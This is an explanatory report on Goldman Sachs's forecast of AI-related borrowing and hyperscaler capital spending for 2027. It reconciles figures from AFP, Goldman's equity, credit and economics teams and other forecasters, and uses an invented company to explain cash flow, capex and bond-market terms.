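# Goldman Sachs's forecast of technology companies' AI borrowing in 2027

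## What did AFP report, and what do its terms mean?

The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported on 6 October 2026 that the technology sector had borrowed about $500 billion in the nine months since January, up from "next to nothing" in 2024, and that the American investment bank Goldman Sachs expected a rise to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Goldman's forecast covers borrowing to pay for artificial intelligence, which mostly means data centres and the servers and chips that fill them.

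Debt is a fairly new way to pay for AI infrastructure. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud and data-centre businesses. Goldman counts five: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. In the first years of the boom, they paid mostly with their own cash. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Goldman was telling clients that a growing share of the money came from borrowing. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin predicting that companies would have to shift from cash to debt because their planned investment had grown so large.

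### The wording of the report

AFP sells its stories to newspapers around the world. The Straits Times in Singapore and Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey both printed its sentence about Goldman in the same words, under the headline *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). AFP reported that Goldman "expects a further ramp-up in 2027", to $1.2 trillion. The sentence doesn't specify what will ramp up, but the one before it is about borrowing, so most readers will take it to mean more borrowing. AFP doesn't name a Goldman document or author, date the forecast, or say which companies or kinds of debt Goldman meant.

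AFP's Spanish text is more explicit. *La efervescencia de la inteligencia artificial dispara la emisión de deuda*, published in Costa Rica by El Financiero, says Goldman expects "la emisión de deuda del sector" (the sector's debt issuance) to rise again, to "1,2 billones" of dollars. A Spanish *billón* is a million million, so this is the same amount as in the English text. The same sentence appears in Paraguay, in La Nación's *Gigantes de la IA se endeudan masivamente y tensionan los mercados financieros* (2026), but both articles copy one agency text and count as one piece of evidence. They establish what AFP meant but not what Goldman wrote, because a reporter who had misread a Goldman note would have repeated the mistake in both languages.

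Eleven days before AFP's story, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) that Goldman's equity strategists also expect the five hyperscalers' capital spending to be $1.2 trillion in 2027. AFP's figure may therefore measure that spending rather than borrowing, a question we return to in a later section.

AFP attributes only the 2027 figure to Goldman and gives no source for the $500 billion. On a podcast that Goldman Sachs (2026) recorded on 3 August, Amanda Lynam, who leads its credit strategy research, put AI-related debt issuance so far that year at nearly $500 billion. Her count covered the whole AI industry, and the hyperscalers made up only about 40% of it. If AFP took its number from the podcast, the number was about two months old by October, and AFP should have written "seven months" instead of "nine months".

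"Next to nothing" in 2024 is true only on a narrow count. On the same podcast, Zach Ablon, who runs Goldman's credit sales desk, recalled that highly rated companies sold $10 billion of AI-related bonds in 2024, about 1% of all the bonds such companies sold. *AI债务泡沫要破了*, by 赵 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, cites a Wall Street Journal count close to his, of $17 billion of bonds in 2024 from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX. But in the note that Fortune saw, Lotfi Karoui and his colleagues at Goldman counted $127 billion of debt in 2024 from what they called AI-related issuers. They counted by borrower, so the total presumably includes debt raised for other purposes.

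The apparent growth depends on which 2024 and 2026 figures are compared. A rise from $17 billion to $500 billion is roughly thirtyfold, while a rise from $127 billion is roughly fourfold. AFP may well have compared a broad count for 2026 with a narrow one for 2024, which would make the growth look steeper than it was on any single definition. The growth is still real. The Journal's six companies sold $108 billion of bonds in 2025 and had already sold about $244 billion by July 2026.

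### Cash, spending and borrowing

Alder, an invented company, rents out computing power. In its first year, it has $100 million left from customers' payments after paying wages, electricity bills, interest and tax. This is its **operating cash flow**. It spends $60 million of that on a building and servers. Because these will last for years, the spending counts as **capital expenditure**, or capex. The remaining $40 million is its **free cash flow**, which it can save, pay out as dividends or use to buy back its own shares.

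In the second year demand for AI takes off and Alder decides to build much faster.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $100 million | $120 million |
| Capital expenditure | $60 million | $200 million |
| Free cash flow | +$40 million | −$80 million |

Alder's business has improved, but it is now $80 million short. Instead of selling new shares, it takes $30 million from its bank account and borrows the other $50 million by selling bonds. Its spending is then four times its borrowing, because it pays for the rest with its own cash.

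The real hyperscalers are in a position close to Alder's in its second year. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), published in late August by the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, forecasts negative free operating cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027. ("Free operating cash flow" is the agency's name for the subtraction in the table, and the agency counts one more hyperscaler than Goldman does.) Lynam was a little less stark three weeks earlier, when she said that capex was quickly approaching operating cash flow and that the companies still had cash on their balance sheets.

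She said the companies are borrowing ahead of an investment programme that will run for several years, while lenders are willing. They also have room to borrow because they carry little debt for their size and credit standing. Alder could have done the same and sold its bonds in year one, before it needed the money. A year's cash shortfall doesn't determine that year's borrowing, because a company may borrow early, borrow to pay for share buybacks, or avoid the bond market by leasing a building that someone else has borrowed to put up. S&P Global Ratings expects companies to rely more on leases and guarantees.

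### The vocabulary of the bond market

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. **Issuance** is the amount of new debt that borrowers sell in a period, and **debt outstanding** is the total they owe on a given day. Suppose Alder owed $90 million when its second year began, and $20 million of that fell due during the year. It sells $50 million of bonds to build and another $20 million to repay the debt that fell due. Its issuance for the year is $70 million, while its debt outstanding rises by $50 million, to $140 million.

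AFP's $500 billion figure is issuance, the new debt sold over nine months. Its $125 billion figure for Oracle is debt outstanding, everything the company owes, so the two can't be meaningfully added or compared. Karoui's $127 billion for 2024 was explicitly gross supply, which means new debt before subtracting repayments of old debt. AFP does not make clear whether its $500 billion is also gross, although bankers nearly always count that way.

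Rating agencies such as S&P grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The higher grades are called **investment grade**, and everything below is **high yield**, because those borrowers have to pay more interest. Many insurers and pension funds have rules that keep them largely or wholly in investment grade. All the hyperscalers are rated investment grade, but much of the debt from the rest of the AI industry, including data-centre projects, is high yield. Ablon estimated in August that AI accounted for about 18% of the year's new investment-grade debt and about the same share of new high-yield debt.

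The interest rate a company pays to borrow is the **yield** on government debt of similar maturity in the same currency, plus a **spread**, the extra that particular company pays. Traders measure spreads in **basis points**, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a company's ten-year bond yields 6.8% when the ten-year US government bond yields 5.3%, its spread is 150 basis points, which adds $750,000 a year to the interest on $50 million of debt.

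AFP reported that even Meta had to offer more than 7% a year, and that riskier cloud specialists had to offer more than 9%. These are full yields, which include both the government bond yield and the spread. The ten-year government bond yielded more than 5.3% at the time, so most of Meta's 7% reflected the general level of interest rates, and only the rest reflected what lenders thought of Meta. (AFP does not give the maturity of Meta's bond, so its exact spread cannot be calculated.) Spreads have also risen. Ablon follows a basket of bonds from leading AI companies, and its spread rose from a low of 74 basis points to nearly twice that over the twelve months to August, which means investors wanted a higher return for taking on the same borrower's risk.

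The **new-issue concession** is the extra yield a company offers on a new bond compared with its bonds already trading. It tends to be larger when the new bond is harder to sell. According to Ablon, concessions on AI deals used to be two or three basis points, but reached 20 on one very large hyperscaler sale.

### Which part of Goldman?

Newspapers write "Goldman expects" about the work of several teams that cover different subjects for different clients. The podcast with Lynam and Ablon carried a notice that the speakers' opinions might not be those of the firm.

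The spending forecasts come from the equity side of Goldman Sachs Research, which studies companies for shareholders. Ryan Hammond leads the team of strategists that forecast $1.2 trillion of capex for the five hyperscalers. He mostly writes about what AI means for share prices. In one piece that Goldman Sachs summarised, he discussed which stocks investors would turn to next as doubts grew about the companies building AI infrastructure.

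Lynam's credit strategists write for lenders. They take capex forecasts from their equity colleagues and work out how much of the spending companies will fund with debt. When the equity analysts raise their forecasts, the implied borrowing also rises, even if the credit strategists haven't changed their own views. Lynam's team also covers borrowers that Hammond's five-company forecast leaves out.

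The sales and trading desks belong to another division and follow the market day by day. Ablon's salespeople talk to the investors who buy the bonds, and Jeffrey Papai trades investment-grade bonds. Their tone can differ a lot from that of the strategists. According to 赵, Papai wrote in July that $25 billion of new AI bonds was now enough to put the market under pressure, when it had once taken more than $75 billion. A few weeks later, Lynam said she was not concerned about the industry's access to capital. They can both be right, since Papai was writing about how much the market could absorb that month and Lynam was talking about whether the money would be available over several years. But journalists could use the two statements to write opposite headlines about Goldman's view.

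Goldman's economists instead measure AI investment across the whole economy, and one of them, Joseph Briggs, thinks hyperscaler capex is a poor guide to it. According to Goldman Sachs (2026), he argues that the usual figure omits private companies and firms outside the United States, includes some spending unrelated to AI, and counts much construction abroad as American. Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong put AI investment in 2026 at about $1.02 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States. The common hyperscaler figure of $794 billion is therefore about $200 billion too low for the world and $200 billion too high for the United States, as 卜 (2026) reported in *8000亿资本开支不是顶*. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that another note by Goldman's economists puts AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or 2% of GDP. That is plainly the $581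 billion American figure, rounded up.

Goldman Sachs Asset Management invests clients' money, so it is a possible buyer of this debt. It publishes its own annual outlook, and Goldman Sachs presented the outlook for 2024 alongside work from its research division, so readers can easily mistake a forecast from the asset managers for one from the analysts.

Another Goldman unit, the Goldman Sachs Global Institute (2026), estimates total AI capital spending on computing equipment, data centres and power at $1.01 trillion in 2027, and does not expect it to reach $1.2 trillion until 2028. Hammond's team forecasts that five companies will spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. Part of the gap must come from timing, because the Institute used projections from early March, and analysts kept raising their numbers in the months before Hammond's late September forecast. Definitions probably explain some of it too,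 since a hyperscaler's capex also pays for things other than AI.

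## Why does Goldman expect hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027?

Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman expects the five hyperscalers to spend about $800 billion in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. The team gave the forecast in a note to clients in late September 2026. Bloomberg reported on the note, and the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية carried the story in *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). The same five companies spent $405 billion in 2025, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026), which describes an earlier Goldman report.

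| Year | Capex of the five | Growth | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $405 billion | | |
| 2026 | $800 billion | about 100% | about $395 billion |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | 54% | about $430 billion |
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion | 12% | about $150 billion |

Growth of 54% from $800 billion gives $1.23 trillion, so the team probably rounded its 2027 figure down. The growth rate nearly halves in 2027, but the companies still add more dollars of spending than in 2026, and the sharp slowdown comes in 2028.

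Goldman has wrongly forecast a slowdown before. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Ben Snider and his colleagues on Goldman's equity team expected AI spending to grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, when it rose about 70%. Growth instead sped up to about 100%. They were right that spending would beat other analysts' estimates, but their error on growth is a reason to treat the forecast of 12% growth in 2028 with caution.

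### Where the number comes from

In June, Hammond's team was still forecasting hyperscaler capex of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. According to *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026), the team reached this figure by assuming that extra investment in AI infrastructure would rise to 2% to 3% of GDP, as investment did in the railway and car booms.

A rough reconstruction comes close to $1.2 trillion. Goldman's economists equate $581 billion with 1.8% of American GDP, which puts GDP at about $32 trillion. A boom worth 3% of GDP, the top of the historical range, would therefore add $970 billion. The hyperscalers were already spending more than $150 billion a year before the boom, as 卜 reported. Together these make about $1.1 trillion, so Goldman's base case seems to assume a boom at the top of the range.

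The team also gave a high case of $1.4 trillion for 2027, using a different method. It estimated how much money the companies could raise from their own cash flow and the investment-grade bond market. Capex usually determines how much companies borrow, but in this method the bond market's capacity helps set the limit on capex.

By September the team had raised its forecast to $1.2 trillion. The Wall Street consensus, roughly the average of analysts' published estimates, had risen more, from $920 billion to $1.1 trillion. The gap between the two therefore shrank from $180 billion to $100 billion in three months, and Hammond's team told clients to expect smaller surprises from then on. A second Goldman team, under the internet analyst Eric Sheridan, thinks the bank's forecast is closer than the consensus to what fund managers expect, according to 赵. If so, spending of $1.2 trillion would surprise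 few shareholders.

Hammond's team said that shortages of electricity, labour and memory chips could hold spending down, as could restrictions on building data centres. A memory chip shortage could also push spending up, because higher chip prices raise the cost of each server. In June Lynam, the credit strategist, warned in Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) that capex estimates were growing much faster than data-centre construction.

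Money is another limit. The note put hyperscaler capex above operating cash flow. Alphabet had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it listed on the stock market, 中财网 reported. Hammond's team concluded that the companies would need more debt and more equity. (Goldman's July estimate was that bonds would cover about a third of the spending.)

### The comparison with the railways

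Hammond and his colleagues wrote that, even under the consensus forecast, capex in 2027 will take a larger share of GDP than any technology investment cycle since the railway expansion of the late nineteenth century. But Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist who measures AI investment across the whole economy, forecasts in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) that it will be 2.5% of American GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, within the 2% to 5% that earlier technology booms reached at their peaks.

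Hammond's and Briggs's figures differ mostly because they count different spending. Hammond counts the companies' entire capex of $1.1 trillion, a little over 3% of GDP. Briggs leaves out what the companies spend abroad and what they were spending before the boom. Even on Hammond's measure, AI would rank near or below the railways.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is higher than either of theirs. In a paper for a Brookings conference, he estimates $10.3 trillion of infrastructure investment through 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, which would also exceed the railway boom, Emily Peck of Axios reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (2026). His figure should be higher because it covers the whole buildout, not just five companies.

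### How much revenue would justify the spending?

Hammond's team estimated that the five hyperscalers need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the coming years to break even on their spending, and that their AI revenue is still below that.

Sheridan's team published a more detailed calculation in the same month, and it shows where a number of this size comes from. It adds SpaceX to the five and counts only AI computing investment in 2026 and 2027, which comes to $1.73 trillion. 赵 set out the assumptions:

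- About 70% of the money buys servers, chips and networking equipment, which Goldman writes off over five years. The other 30% buys land and buildings, which it writes off over fifteen. Depreciation, the yearly cost of assets wearing out, is then $276 billion.
- A gigawatt of computing capacity costs $42 billion to build, so the companies get about 41 gigawatts. Each costs some $836 million a year to run, or $34 billion for all of them.

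These costs add up to about $310 billion a year, which is the revenue the six companies would need to break even. It nearly matches Hammond's $300 billion, although he counts one company fewer.

Sheridan's main test is a return of 15% a year on the capital invested. To meet it, the companies would need another $164 billion a year of profit before interest and tax, which raises the revenue they need to about $475 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over 2028 to 2030. The calculation uses an after-tax profit of $129.5 billion a year, which is 15% of only half the $1.73 trillion. A 15% return on the full amount would take twice that profit. Goldman may be using the lower figure to allow for the assets losing value as they age.

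The result also depends heavily on how long the chips last. Nvidia releases new ones every year, and some sceptics think three years is a more realistic life than five. With a three-year life, yearly depreciation on the hardware would rise from about $240 billion to $400 billion, and break-even revenue from about $310 billion to $470 billion. Companies that had hoped for a 15% return would then roughly break even.

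Hammond's team thinks users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns, rather than just break even, and for the companies selling those applications to keep high margins after paying for computing. The $1 trillion can't be compared directly with the $300 billion, because it is what users would pay for applications, and only part of that would reach the hyperscalers as payment for computing. Worldwide spending on all software is about $1.5 trillion in 2026, so users would have to spend about two-thirds as much again on AI.

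Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one of the largest sellers of AI, but its annualised revenue is less than a fifteenth of the $1 trillion. Peck reported on 30 September 2026 that this figure, which projects revenue over a short period across a full year, had passed $65 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion, so it is growing very fast.

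Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, whose analysis Peck also described, are more pessimistic than Goldman. They found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six hyperscalers have spent since 2024 and the AI revenue they have taken in. For the investment to pay off, the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue next year and, presumably, keep it at that level for a decade. (Peck's wording could also mean tripling it every year, which they couldn't do for long.) Cummings expects someone to make trillions of dollars in profit eventually, but not soon enough to justify the current pace of spending.

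The optimists' best evidence comes from the cloud businesses. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle grew 48% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also had a combined backlog of $1.7 trillion in signed contracts for services they had yet to deliver. To earn Sheridan's 15%, those three would need revenue of about $1 trillion over 2028 to 2030, equal to 59% of the backlog.

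The backlog is less reassuring than it looks. 赵 noted that a considerable part of it comes from a few AI laboratories, which can pay only while investors keep funding them. It also includes some business outside the cloud. And there was still little sign of wide use among ordinary companies in June, when 龙 reported that only 2% of companies had quantified how much AI productivity gains added to their profits.

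### How the forecast rose during 2026

In January analysts expected the five companies to spend $1.14 trillion over 2026 and 2027 combined. By September they expected $1.89 trillion, 66% more, according to 赵. Goldman now forecasts more spending in 2027 alone than analysts expected in January for both years.

Goldman forecast 2027 spending of $1.1 trillion in Hammond's June note and "nearly" $1.2 trillion in the report that 中财网 described on 29 July, two months before the September note. Its estimate for 2026 changed more over those two months, rising from $750 billion in the July report to $800 billion in Hammond's September note.

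Goldman's analysts also add up spending over the six years from 2025 to 2030, and journalists often quote these totals without the dates. The total was $4.5 trillion before the companies reported their first-quarter results and $5.3 trillion by 12 June, according to Goldman Sachs. A month later it was $5.8 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *高盛：云巨头五年AI资本开支或达5.8万亿美元，单一债券市场难以满足融资需求*.

The last increase, from $5.3 trillion to $5.8 trillion, may come partly from counting one more company. Goldman's June page doesn't name the companies, but investingLive (2026) attributed the $5.3 trillion to Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. 钛媒体 lists those four and Oracle for the $5.8 trillion. investingLive's account isn't very reliable, because it also gives this year's capex as last year's. Still, Oracle would add about $500 billion. Sheridan's team expects it to invest a total of $165 billion in AI in 2026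 and 2027, and three more years at a slightly higher rate would bring the total to most of that amount. The four larger companies also published no new quarterly results between the two forecasts. The earlier increase, from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion, is more likely to be a real change of view, since Goldman presents the two figures as versions of the same total.

Sheridan's team has since forecast that its group of six will spend $4.14 trillion on AI from 2028 to 2030, an average of $1.38 trillion a year. That is very close to Hammond's $1.4 trillion for 2028. Goldman appears to expect spending to climb steeply until 2027 and then stay near its new level.

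### Goldman's wider count of AI investment

Goldman also forecasts that AI investment by all companies worldwide will rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reported these figures on 18 November from Goldman's outlook for the year. They don't replace or contradict Hammond's $1.2 trillion, which covers only five companies.

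Briggs's team explained in August that it starts with hyperscaler capex and subtracts what those companies spent in 2022, because it believes nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. It then adds spending by companies that the hyperscaler figure omits. Where it can, the team excludes finance leases, because the lessor may already have counted the same servers as its own capex. Two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other using national accounts and trade data, gave totals within about 4% of the main estimate. Briggs acknowledges that some assumptions are hard to verify.

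If the November outlook is based on capex figures like Hammond's, the five hyperscalers account for more than $1 trillion of the $1.8 trillion, after subtracting their earlier spending. Everyone else would then invest about $700 billion, up from perhaps $450 billion in 2026.

The $1.1 trillion figure is particularly easy to misread because it has been Hammond's June forecast for five companies in 2027, the September consensus for the same companies and year, and the economists' estimate for the whole world in 2026.

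### What the companies and other forecasters expect

The companies have firm spending plans only through the end of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of cloud companies' spending, reports that after third-quarter results in late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, a small example of the physical limits Hammond's team had warned about a month earlier. Adding Oracle's spending makes the total consistent with Goldman's $800 billion.

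Fitzgerald describes the companies' statements about 2027 spending as "early qualitative guidance". Investors can use it to judge the direction of spending, but it includes no combined budget to compare with Goldman's forecast.

The recent pace of spending makes Goldman's forecast plausible. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second, and their guidance implies a similar amount in the fourth. If they kept to that level, they would spend about $860 billion in 2027. To reach Goldman's total of $1.2 trillion, they would need to spend about $1.1 trillion, assuming Oracle spends around $100 billion. They would do so if their spending grew by 10% a quarter, less than half the third quarter's rate.

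Most other forecasts for 2027 are higher, and most cover more companies. S&P Global Ratings projected in August that hyperscaler capex would pass $1.3 trillion, probably for the six companies whose cash flow it examined. The research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion, but for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce expects spending to grow 60%, up from its earlier forecast of 50% and not far from Goldman's 54%.

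| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman, Hammond's team (September) | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | Capex of five American hyperscalers |
| Wall Street consensus (September) | about $790 billion | $1.1 trillion | Capex of the same five |
| S&P Global Ratings (August) | | over $1.3 trillion | Hyperscaler capex, probably six companies |
| TrendForce | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | Capex of nine cloud companies, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu |
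| Goldman's economists (November) | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | AI investment by all companies worldwide |

In June, JPMorgan raised its estimate of worldwide spending on AI and data centres by 2030 to about $5.5 trillion, up $400 billion from its estimate the previous November, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). If that total is cumulative, as it seems to be, JPMorgan expected less spending worldwide than Goldman expected from five companies a month later. Different starting years could explain some of the gap, but JPMorgan was probably also more cautious.

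## How does Goldman turn planned spending into a forecast of bond sales?

Goldman's credit strategists multiply the hyperscalers' capital spending by the share they expect the companies to fund with debt. On Goldman Sachs's August podcast, Amanda Lynam put that share at 27% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, and said it would peak at 35% in 2027.

| Year | Capex of the five | Debt share | Bond sales |
|---|---|---|---|
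| 2025 | $405 billion | 27% | $108 billion |
| 2026 | $750 billion | 33% | about $250 billion |
| 2027 | nearly $1.2 trillion | 35% | $400 billion to $420 billion |

For 2025, the strategists knew both dollar figures and divided bond sales by spending. The other two rows are forecasts. 中财网 gave the 2027 result as about $400 billion, which is 35% of $1.14 trillion. If spending were $1.2 trillion, the same percentage would give $420 billion in bond sales.

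The forecast covers investment-grade bonds that the five companies sell worldwide, in any currency. It leaves out leases, their data-centre partners' debt, and borrowing by the rest of the AI industry.

Goldman compares all the bonds these companies sell in a year with all their capex. Nobody traces the money from a particular bond to a particular data centre. The total includes bonds that replace old ones, but this matters little because these companies have little debt falling due. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, instead measured how much the companies' total debt grew. The increase equalled 9% of capex in the 2024 fiscal year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, which is close to Goldman's 33%.

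The choice of capex figure matters more. In July, FactSet expected the five companies to spend just over $690 billion in cash during their 2026 fiscal years. The companies' own guidance for the calendar year was nearly $800 billion, partly because it included finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases. Bond sales of $250 billion are 36% of the lower figure and 31% of the higher one. That five-point difference is larger than the two-point rise Goldman forecasts between 2026 and 2027.

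### Why Lynam forecasts a share

Lynam said she preferred a percentage to a dollar estimate because analysts kept raising their capex forecasts. When Ryan Hammond's team raised its 2026 figure from $750 billion to $800 billion, for example, the implied bond sales rose by about $17 billion.

The weakness of a fixed share is that extra spending doesn't bring in extra cash straight away. Alder, the invented company from earlier, spent $200 million in its second year and borrowed $50 million of that, a debt share of 25%. Suppose it spends another $40 million. At the same share, it would sell $10 million more in bonds. But its customers aren't paying it any more than before, so it has to find the whole $40 million from its bank account, lenders or shareholders.

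The hyperscalers are now in the same position. If their capex is above or below the forecast, their borrowing will probably rise or fall by more than a fixed 35% share implies. Goldman raises the share from year to year, but Lynam didn't give different shares for different levels of spending in the same year.

She expects the share to peak in 2027 because the companies describe a delay of three months to two years between investing and earning money from it. Capex is also catching up with operating cash flow, which leaves less spare cash than in earlier years. Her timing fits Hammond's forecast that capex growth will slow to 12% in 2028. Operating cash flow has been growing by more than 20% a year, and if that continues, the funding gap will start to close.

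The dollar amount of borrowing could keep rising after the debt share peaks. If capex reaches $1.4 trillion in 2028, as Hammond expects, the debt share would have to drop to 30% just to hold bond sales at $420 billion. S&P Global Ratings forecasts that the cash flow of six hyperscalers (Goldman's five plus SpaceX) won't recover until 2029, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

### What the hyperscalers borrowed from 2024 to August 2026

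Goldman's teams disagree about how much hyperscalers borrowed in 2025. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that Hammond's team had counted $121 billion of new hyperscaler debt since January, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Lynam's team counts only $108 billion for the whole of 2025, so the two teams must define the debt differently. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, gives a higher figure of $136 billion.

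Using the higher count, the debt share in 2025 was about a third, roughly where Goldman puts it for 2026. Borrowing would then have grown in line with capex since 2025, and the rise from 27% to 35% in Goldman's figures would look less like a trend.

The jump from 2024 to 2025 appears in all of these counts. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024. At FactSet's 9%, they would have added about $22 billion of debt, which is in the same range as the Wall Street Journal's count of $17 billion of bonds.

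The counts for 2026 agree more closely. Lynam put the total at $194 billion by the start of August, and Advisor Perspectives reported nearly $200 billion for the first half of the year. The bond manager PIMCO (2026) counted $136 billion of bonds eligible for the main market indices and another $58 billion. These also add up to $194 billion, so PIMCO and Goldman may well be using the same data.

中财网 dates the $194 billion to the first half, so the number may have been a month old when Lynam quoted it. Either way, her forecast of $250 billion for the year left only $56 billion for the remaining months, so Goldman was expecting the companies' borrowing to slow sharply.

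### The cash shortfall

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted growth curves to the five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and cash capex about 70%. On these curves, capex overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, although starting the cash-flow curve at a different date could move the crossing a quarter either way.

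Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Their free cash flow was therefore minus $14 billion, compared with plus $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in figures going back to 2011.

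Most of the shortfall came in the third quarter. 王 gives free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion for Meta, while Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion. Together the four were about $26 billion short. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, likewise found that only Microsoft had positive free cash flow among five big spenders, though his five included SpaceX instead of Oracle.

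Earlier in the year, analysts had forecast about $4 billion of positive free cash flow for the same four companies in the same quarter, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*. The actual figure was about $30 billion lower.

Amazon's decline was the steepest. Its free cash flow was $1.2 billion in the year to March, according to the stock exchange operator Euronext, and minus $42.4 billion in the year to September. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta also turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's curves implied, by three quarters at Alphabet and a year at Meta. Alphabet's third quarter may be misleading, though, because a $5.2 billion payment for a European Union fine made up more than half the shortfall, and the company was also building up a stock of its own AI chips to sell.

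For 2027, *Le développement de l'IA coûte si cher à Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta*, on the French technology site Developpez, gives a forecast of minus $125 billion for the five companies combined. That amount is less than a third of the bonds Goldman expects them to sell, but using Goldman's own capex forecast in the calculation explains the difference.

At the pace of the first nine months, the companies will bring in about $725 billion from operations in 2026. If that grows at Epoch AI's 23% rate, it will reach about $890 billion in 2027, about $310 billion less than capex of $1.2 trillion. Dividends take about $50 billion a year, and maturing debt might take another $20 billion. The companies would then need about $380 billion from outside financing or their savings.

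This rough calculation comes close to Goldman's $400 billion to $420 billion, but it could be too high. Operating cash flow grew faster than 23% over the past year, closer to 29% on Ehsan's figures. If that growth continued, the funding need would fall by about $40 billion. Some of the $1.2 trillion may also be finance leases, which require little cash upfront.

### Why companies with cash still borrow

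Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities when it reported its $2.1 billion shortfall (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Microsoft had no shortfall, yet on 29 October it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in US dollars since 2017. Alphabet was $9.1 billion short in the third quarter and raised about $41 billion, $29 billion of it from debt.

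Lynam's explanation starts with how little debt these companies have. FactSet found that four of the five had total debt of about one year's EBITDA or less. (EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the yearly write-down of assets, and lenders use it as a rough measure of how much debt a company can carry.) Lynam compared the hyperscalers with drug and telecoms companies that took on debt deliberately, for instance to buy a rival. A company with a top credit rating may decide it doesn't need one quite so high. The hyperscalers talk publicly about strong balance sheets but generally don't commit to a particular rating or level of debt, which leaves them room to borrow more.

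The hyperscalers also want the money before they need it. Microsoft expects capex of over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, up from $39.4 billion in the third, so its surplus is shrinking. FactSet adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are expected to list on the stock market, and the hyperscalers have good reason to raise money before those companies ask the same investors for theirs. Borrowing early mostly costs some extra interest. Lynam thinks the investments would probably still be worthwhile at a slightly higher cost of capital, given the returns the companies say they are aiming for.

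The companies have already used up one alternative to borrowing, which is cutting share buybacks. According to Ehsan, the five reduced buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. That freed $68 billion, but too little is left to cut for them to save that much again. The reduction also addresses a worry that Lynam said creditors have, that companies will borrow to buy back their own shares.

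New shares are the other main source of outside money. A company never has to repay that money or pay interest on it, but each existing share then earns a smaller part of the profits. Alphabet arranged to sell $84.75 billion of shares in June 2026, the largest share sale ever by a listed company. According to FactSet, $44.75 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI capex, and most of the rest was to cover tax on employees' share awards. Meta is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

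Lynam did not forecast the split between debt and shares, which she said depends on each company and on what it thinks of its own share price. But her 35% figure includes a guess about that split. If more of the companies follow Alphabet, the proportion of debt should be lower.

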